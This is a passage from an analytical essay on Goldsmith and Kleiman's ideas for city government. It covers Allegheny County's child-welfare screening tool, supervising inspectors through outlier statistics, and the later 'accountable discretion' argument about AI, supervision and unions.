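It is harder to tell whether the alarms saved lives. The fire superintendent said that structure fires had fallen, but alarms mostly warn people about fires rather than prevent them. Deaths would be a better measure, but there are only four or five a year, so the city could need many years to tell a real improvement from luck. The superintendent also recalled a 2015 fire at which crews found 11 people standing safely on the front lawn.

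### Allegheny County's data warehouse

Goldsmith and Kleiman open their chapter on employees with the child welfare caseworkers of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. This case is more sensitive than inspections and smoke alarms, which involve fairly impersonal data. The county says its data warehouse joins records from more than 20 sources, including child protective services, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings.

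According to Meeting of the Minds, caseworkers who respond to an allegation of abuse can see the family's history with child welfare, mental health services and the criminal justice system. They also get prompt updates when a child is suspended from school or a baby is born into a home with a previous abuse case.

Suppose a neighbour reports that a four-year-old was alone in the yard at dusk. That happens in plenty of careful families, and a caseworker might reasonably leave it. If the data warehouse shows two similar reports and a parent who dropped out of drug treatment last month, the caseworker has good reason to visit. But if the records show that the parent has since finished treatment, the family probably needs less attention than an old report alone would suggest.

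### The screening tool

Caseworkers who use the warehouse weigh the records themselves. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a separate system that draws on the warehouse, applies a formula to the records to help call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the system has been in use since August 2016.

The tool gives each family a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. In the first version researchers studied, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could waive it.

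A software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, and used the fault to compare the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

The screeners took the tool seriously. They investigated 71 percent of families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58 percent of similar families before the tool existed. But they often overrode it, investigating 66 percent of all the families it flagged as mandatory and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent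 of the others.

These results are encouraging, although most of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation. The "correct" score is only the tool's own estimate of risk, but the investigators' later decisions offer some independent support for it. When they visited the families whose mid-range scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

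De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still consult the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. This is a good argument for the warehouse, since an employee who sees only a score is unlikely to notice when it is wrong. It is also a reason to worry about new screeners, who have never worked without the score.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* (2022).

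| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original analysis had put the last two gaps at 9 and 20 points, so this finding held up. But the hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, which may explain some of the difference. The gap was already 7.8 points before the tool, so the screeners mostly kept the tool from widening it.

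The tool had also looked 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, but with the new data it looked 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes how workers discounted old records. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and said that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

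The strongest recent evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026), a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

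The teams' notes suggest that they achieved this because the score saved them some of the effort of looking up a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They did not do it by investigating the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because the agency could not legally leave the decision to a machine.

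The trial is good evidence for giving employees both data and discretion. But the tool used only past child welfare records, which the workers could already see, so the trial doesn't show that an agency needs jail or mental health records to get the benefit.

### Privacy and biased records

Collecting data more widely has drawbacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Allegheny's tool reportedly came under legal scrutiny for its use of disability information. It also describes the objection that a record of using public services is often a sign of poverty. A family that goes to a public clinic appears in the county's data, while one that pays for private therapy may not, so the poorer family can look riskier simply because the county knows more about it.

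The tool's creators reply that the extra records might be justifiable because they make the predictions more accurate. But the tool predicts removals from home, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions. If caseworkers have watched poor families more closely in the past, they have probably removed more of their children, and the tool will count those removals as evidence of risk. The warehouse has this problem too, since a caseworker may be more suspicious of a family with a thicker file.

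Goldsmith discussed both worries in Harvard Magazine's *Analytics has the power to transform government*, an article about his earlier book *The Responsive City*. His example was HHS-Connect, a New York system that let authorised workers temporarily link a client's school, court and social service records. Residents' fears of "Big Brother" and lawyers' concerns about their clients' privacy nearly stopped it. Goldsmith insisted that such systems help workers learn as much as possible before they decide whether to remove a child, and are not "a score card" that determines when to do so.

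That is a reasonable answer to the fear of automatic decisions, and the screeners in Allegheny did use their own judgement. It addresses privacy less well, because some families object to the very goal of learning as much as possible. Goldsmith and Kleiman leave the privacy rules to city hall and don't specify in their opening chapter which records a caseworker should be unable to see.

### Supervising by outliers

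Goldsmith and Kleiman would use software to find inspectors with unusual violation counts. The same software could also identify inspectors who spend an unusually long or short time at each establishment.

In a hypothetical department, inspectors typically cite 20 percent of the premises they visit, so an inspector who visits 100 premises should cite about 20. Chance will move that number up or down. The usual measure of this spread, the standard deviation, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. An inspector who cites 40 is five standard deviations above the expected number, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

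Another inspector cites 4 premises out of 10. The rate is the same, but the evidence is weak, because an ordinary inspector would cite at least 4 out of 10 about one time in eight. In a department of 36 inspectors, about four would do so by chance.

Neither figure shows that the inspector is wrong, because the calculation treats all premises as alike and the strict inspector may have the district with the worst kitchens. In Chicago, Singh and colleagues checked this by looking at restaurants that different groups of inspectors had visited. The strictest group still cited about 40 percent of them and the most lenient 2.5 percent, so differences between restaurants were not the main reason for the gap in citation rates.

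Even that does not show who was right because, as Singh and colleagues point out, inspectors can teach an owner or help fix a fault during the visit instead of citing it. An inspector with a low citation rate could therefore be lazy, or could be the kind of problem-solver Goldsmith and Kleiman want to encourage. A manager could find out by sending a second inspector to some of the same premises soon afterwards.

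Employees will probably also stay close to the average if they know that managers question anyone far from it, even when that means citing an owner who only needed advice. The software would then produce much the same uniformity as the rulebook it replaced.

Goldsmith and Kleiman expect most civil servants to enjoy their work more once they can avoid counterproductive rules. They may well be right, but those employees would also have to accept GPS tracking and regular comparison with their colleagues. Unions could make the exchange fairer by negotiating how managers use the data. A manager who sees an unusual number might first talk to the employee or order a second inspection, and discipline the employee only after finding something wrong.

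## Goldsmith's later argument about AI and employees' discretion

Goldsmith and Kleiman propose giving city employees more discretion in return for closer monitoring, and Goldsmith has returned to this exchange repeatedly since 2017. In the book's opening chapter, which Brookings published, they write briefly that the trade-off between discretion and accountability "can be replaced with a better balance", with accountability "defined more in terms of outcomes". They list tools there for monitoring employees but say much less about how employees would use technology to make better decisions.

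In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), Goldsmith and Juncheng Yang, then a doctoral student at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, supplied some of the missing detail. They proposed using AI to find the passages in a long regulation that apply to a given case, so that employees spend less time searching and miss less. Supervisors would use AI to check whether employees treat similar people alike, whether they had proper grounds for a fine, and whether their language shows bias.

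In February 2026 the journal *Urban Governance* accepted Goldsmith and Yang's revised version, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Goldsmith (2026) then explained the idea to general readers in *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, which Vital City, a New York policy journal, published on 29 April.

Much of the argument is the same as in 2017. Goldsmith still blames the rules that reformers wrote against Tammany Hall, mentions the New York park, and wants supervisors to look for employees with unusual records. But in 2017 he and Kleiman relied on a central team of analysts to study the city's data. Goldsmith now argues that an employee could ask AI for the evidence in ordinary language and get it while still deciding. The later argument is about employees and their supervisors, and mostly omits the outside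 partners who make up half of the book's model.

The later work also puts less emphasis on outcomes. Under the 2017 definition, a city would judge food inspectors partly by whether fewer diners fell ill. The later work focuses mainly on whether inspectors can justify their decisions and treat similar owners alike. That is easier to check, but an inspector could be consistent and keep excellent records without preventing much food poisoning.

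### The inspector and the mozzarella

When Goldsmith was deputy mayor, a restaurant owner in Queens complained loudly to him about a fine from health inspectors for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while making pizzas. In the Vital City essay, Goldsmith imagines the same inspection with AI.

The inspector sees that this is a first-time problem in an otherwise clean kitchen, so she gives the owner a warning instead of a fine and explains how to meet the intent of the rule. The software handles the routine paperwork and records who decided what and why.

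Her supervisor does not have to approve the warning, but reviews the pattern of decisions afterwards. If one inspector gives warnings at twice the rate of colleagues in similar neighbourhoods, the supervisor has a "coaching conversation" with that inspector. If fines in a borough follow the owner's race more closely than the severity of the violation, the city has found a problem that could have gone unnoticed for years under the old system. No supervisor can read every file from dozens of inspectors, so the AI goes through them all and flags the few that need a second look.

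Goldsmith and Yang call this arrangement "accountable discretion". Employees get room to judge, while technology keeps their decisions traceable and open to review.

Even with the software, the inspector has to impose a fine if the health code requires one, until the city changes the code. If the code already allows a warning, she could have checked the restaurant's history in an ordinary database. In this example, AI therefore helps mainly by making supervision easier. A supervisor who reads a random 5 percent of the files has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular bad decision. If software can check every file reasonably well, the city has less reason to forbid warnings.

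Goldsmith's traffic engineer faces the same limit. With AI she could pull up crash data, pedestrian counts and the ages of nearby residents in seconds, then give older people more time to cross a wide street. In the real case, the traffic engineering manual did not allow this. Better data would help her argue for an exception, but she would still need someone to give her the authority to make one.

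### Where the discretion goes

In 2002 Bovens and Stavros Zouridis warned that automation could take decisions away from frontline officials, while others replied that better information helps officials use their judgement. Goldsmith and Yang think both effects occur, depending on the task. They argue that AI redistributes discretion instead of removing it, drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier's account of rigid organisations, in which strict rules push discretion towards the areas where uncertainty remains.

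In a later interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith said that discretion "moves". Some goes up to the managers who review patterns, and some to the people who design the software. The rest stays with frontline employees, who handle exceptions and cases that depend on context.

The discretion that goes to designers deserves the most scrutiny. In the pizzeria example, somebody has to decide which neighbourhoods count as similar and how unusual an inspector must be before the software flags her. These choices affect every inspector in the department, and the person who makes them may work for a private company. Goldsmith and Yang warn that a city treating AI as a technical purchase may hand decisions about public values to designers whom the public cannot question.

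They also sort accountability into three kinds:

- **Political accountability** is what an employee owes to supervisors. The name is a little confusing, since most supervisors don't stand for election.
- **Professional accountability** is owed to colleagues and to the standards of the occupation.
- **Participatory accountability** is owed to residents, who can give feedback, challenge decisions and help make them.

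AI strengthens political accountability most directly, because supervisors can see more. The case that it strengthens participatory accountability is weaker. One of Goldsmith and Yang's examples is Kommune-Kari, a Norwegian municipal chatbot that answers residents' questions at any hour. Staff study anonymised logs of the conversations to find recurring problems. The service is useful, but it falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a resident who gets a clear answer has not made any official justify a decision.

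Goldsmith and Yang summarise their theory in a diagram with discretion on one axis and accountability on the other. They draw a downward-sloping line, and a city on it can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. AI pushes the line outward, so the city could have more of both.

The diagram shows one course a city could take. A city could instead keep the whole rulebook and use AI only to watch its employees more closely, which would raise accountability without changing their discretion. The diagram's line comes from theory, not data. Goldsmith and Yang suggest studying accountable discretion by asking officials how free they feel to decide and using computer records to see when they follow or override the software. They do not want researchers to measure this discretion as a score or percentage.

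### Spain, Denmark, Sweden and Brazil

Goldsmith and Yang support the theory with cases from other researchers. Valencia's regional government uses a system called SALER to detect possible financial irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point, can override them, and tell the IT staff how to improve the risk indicators. But inspectors had trouble understanding the model's logic and were unsure who was responsible for what.

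Danish job placement offices give caseworkers a prediction of each client's risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers can reject the suggestions that come with it, and they discuss borderline cases together. They also noticed that the scores encouraged them to concentrate on "easier" clients. This takes time away from people who need more help, though it may look efficient.

The most encouraging case is from Sweden, where two municipalities automated routine parts of their social assistance work. In Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility assessments, which let caseworkers concentrate on their clients. Malmö used the time it saved to hold more frequent follow-up meetings. Caseworkers helped design the automated rules and stepped in when a case needed judgement. But the researchers' findings suggest a risk that staff will attend to procedure at the expense of fairness and empathy.

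Brazil's environmental military police had a worse experience. Commanders can follow patrols by GPS, read logs of interventions and check whether officers keep to protocol. Officers reported that the dashboards led them to focus on what could be measured, such as how often they patrolled, and to rely less on their own judgement of the situation. Goldsmith and Kleiman object to this sort of compliance measure in their book, and in this case better technology made the problem worse.

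Employees kept a good deal of discretion in three of the cases, but in Brazil supervision grew partly at the expense of discretion. Goldsmith and Yang report no before-and-after measurements of discretion and accountability for any of the four cases, so the cases cannot show that AI raised both.

The cases also involve older technology than the argument does. The Swedish software follows fixed rules, the Danish tool predicts a risk, and SALER raises alerts. None is an assistant that an inspector could question during a visit. Goldsmith and Yang describe their article as conceptual, acknowledge that it includes some rule-based automation, and call for empirical studies to test the theory.

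### Five principles, and the unions

Goldsmith and Yang propose five principles for cities that want accountable discretion. Every employee, including those without a technical background, should benefit from AI through training and equal access to the tools. Cities should reform civil service rules and union agreements so that jobs can change. They should protect personal data and check its quality. Human judgement should remain the final authority. Residents should be able to understand the systems and influence how the city designs and monitors them.

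Civil service and union reform will probably be the hardest. Many job descriptions leave out work such as overseeing data or evaluating a model, and bargaining rules can stop managers from reassigning duties. Goldsmith and Yang suggest adding pilot clauses to labour agreements to allow temporary experiments while protecting jobs. This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when they wrote that AI could help agencies work together "without the necessity of organizational, structural changes".

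Goldsmith concedes in the Vital City essay that state and local laws govern civil service procedures and that decades of litigation have complicated them. Unions will also need persuading. He advises mayors with good labour relations to start now and to show that humans remain involved "at every decision point".

Pennsylvania offers one model, which the communication scholar Samantha Shorey describes in the Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* (2025), a report otherwise much more sceptical than Goldsmith. The governor's office issued an executive order in 2025 and announced it jointly with SEIU, the union that represents the state's benefits and social services workers. The order commits the state to prioritising employees' expertise, and Shorey expects it to produce a joint group to evaluate AI from the workers' point of view.

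### Would a record make employees cautious?

The most serious objection to accountable discretion is that making every decision reviewable gives employees more to fear, and Goldsmith and Kleiman themselves argue that fear of punishment makes bureaucrats cling to rules. They also quote the political scientist Charles Goodsell, who wrote that auditors, judges, legislators and journalists "continuously" monitor public employees.

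Suppose the inspector gives the pizzeria a warning and a customer falls ill the next week. The record shows that she saw the problem and chose to be lenient. If she had imposed the fine, nobody would have blamed her. An inspector who thinks this through may decide to fine everyone.

The record could also protect the inspector by showing that she checked the restaurant's history and had a sensible reason for the warning. Whether it makes inspectors bolder or more timid probably depends on how managers use it. Inspectors have less to fear if managers question harsh fines as often as lenient warnings and do not punish reasonable decisions that turn out badly. In Goldsmith's example, though, the coaching conversation is with the inspector who gives many warnings.

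Goldsmith and Yang accept much of this objection. They write that visibility strengthens accountability but "can narrow professional judgment", and that employees may stop trusting tools they see as instruments of control. They cite research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on legal professionals who resisted algorithmic oversight by obscuring data and dragging their feet. In such cases employees still use discretion, but their managers can no longer see it.

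Even an accurate record can leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. Goldsmith and Yang mention a study of subsidies in the Netherlands, where the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An entry that reads "warning issued, first violation" looks the same whether the inspector thought carefully or clicked the first option.

They propose limiting the monitoring. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that AI oversight "cannot become surveillance", but he said in the same interview that every judgement would remain reviewable. An inspector probably could not tell this review from surveillance unless the city spelled out what managers may look at, how long they may keep it and when they may use it for discipline.

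### Relying on the software's advice

Employees might also follow the AI too readily. Shorey cites research showing that people tend to defer to an algorithm even when other information contradicts it, and are more likely to defer when its advice fits a cultural stereotype. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study by Selten and colleagues, who found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. If so, AI may do little to correct an inspector who already suspects the wrong restaurants.

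Not all the evidence supports this view. The screeners in Allegheny County often overrode the risk scores they were given. In a randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children whose social workers could see a score. This is the strongest measured result from 2025 and 2026 discussed here. But the trial tested a risk score, so it provides little evidence about what happens when managers also review every decision.

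Goldsmith and Yang want cities to decide in advance how far AI may go, considering the stakes of each type of decision and whether officials can reverse it. Officials should be able to question or override the software without penalty and record why they disagree. Review committees or ethics boards would handle contested cases.

These safeguards are sensible, but they could be less effective if employees have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the AI, because a busy employee will save time by agreeing. A city could avoid this by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the AI's advice.

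Nevada shows how hard oversight can be. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the state was developing a tool for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals that would transcribe each hearing, summarise the evidence and recommend a decision for a human reviewer to approve or override. Legal experts warned that reviewers might feel pressure to hurry, and it was unclear whether anyone could legally overturn a bad recommendation once a reviewer had agreed to it. A state official also described the AI as "somewhat of a training tool" because it could find laws that reviewers did not know, but reviewers who learn the law from the software will have trouble noticing when it gets the law wrong.

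Shorey doubts that automating routine work will make public jobs better. If a chatbot answers the easy questions, employees spend all day on the difficult ones, often with people the chatbot has already frustrated. Goldsmith expects the same change to leave employees "more time judging". Both could be right, since work can become more interesting and more tiring at once. Shorey also cites the information studies scholar Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight shifts responsibility for AI from the companies that make it and the agencies that buy it to workers.

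Some of her other evidence is out of date. New York's chatbot told a journalist that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. AI models have improved considerably since then, so mistakes like this are now a weaker objection.

Her point about context does not depend on how good the models are. Employees learn a lot by talking to people, and they may lose that knowledge if software does the talking. When Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews for food and medical benefits with online forms and a call centre, denials rose by 50 percent. That programme relied on inexperienced staff more than on AI, but it shows what can go wrong when the person deciding has never met the applicant. An official who reads only a chatbot's summary of an applicant's answers has the same problem, but the Queens inspector avoids it because she is standing in the kitchen.

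### AI agents and Kleiman's own work

Goldsmith has since turned to AI agents, software that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Agentic City* describes agents that would help residents get permits, route requests between agencies and guide people through a process from start to finish. The programme promises to free employees for harder problems rather than replace them. It targets the "century-old bureaucratic operating system", much as *A New City O/S* did. Goldsmith and Oliver Wise introduced the idea in a 2026 article for Fast Company.

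AI agents make it harder to keep humans involved at every decision point. In the Vital City essay, Goldsmith imagines a family that opens a restaurant in the Bronx by giving its details once, in any language, to a single AI service that sends them to every office concerned. The family would still have to wait for a dozen employees if each step needed an employee's approval. Without any approvals, though, the AI would make some decisions that look like routing, such as whether a café with a small bar needs a different licence. Cities would have to decide in advance which steps need an employee, much as Goldsmith and Yang recommend for other uses of AI.

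In *From Asphalt to Algorithms*, Goldsmith again treats the city as a hub. He calls for shared standards and protocols that the city controls, so that products from many vendors work as one system. Otherwise each agency could buy its own AI agent, and the family in the Bronx would have to deal with a dozen chatbots instead of a dozen offices.

Goldsmith's main worry is that cities will buy AI and change nothing else. He told Harvard Kennedy School that many governments still treat AI mainly as a procurement issue and risk layering it onto an outdated bureaucracy. In the same interview, he praised Boston for using AI tools to give employees easier access to data, and Portland for using targeted pilots to build public support over time. He had already argued at the end of 2025, in the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast episode *Rethinking Government in 2026*, that cities must change their processes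 and not just add technology.

Kleiman has worked on AI separately from Goldsmith. *Making AI Work for the Public* (Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia, 2025) proposes a framework for local governments adopting AI. New America, a Washington think tank, published the report through its RethinkAI coalition. According to The Philadelphia Citizen, the coalition builds AI pilots with communities and turns the findings into policy recommendations.
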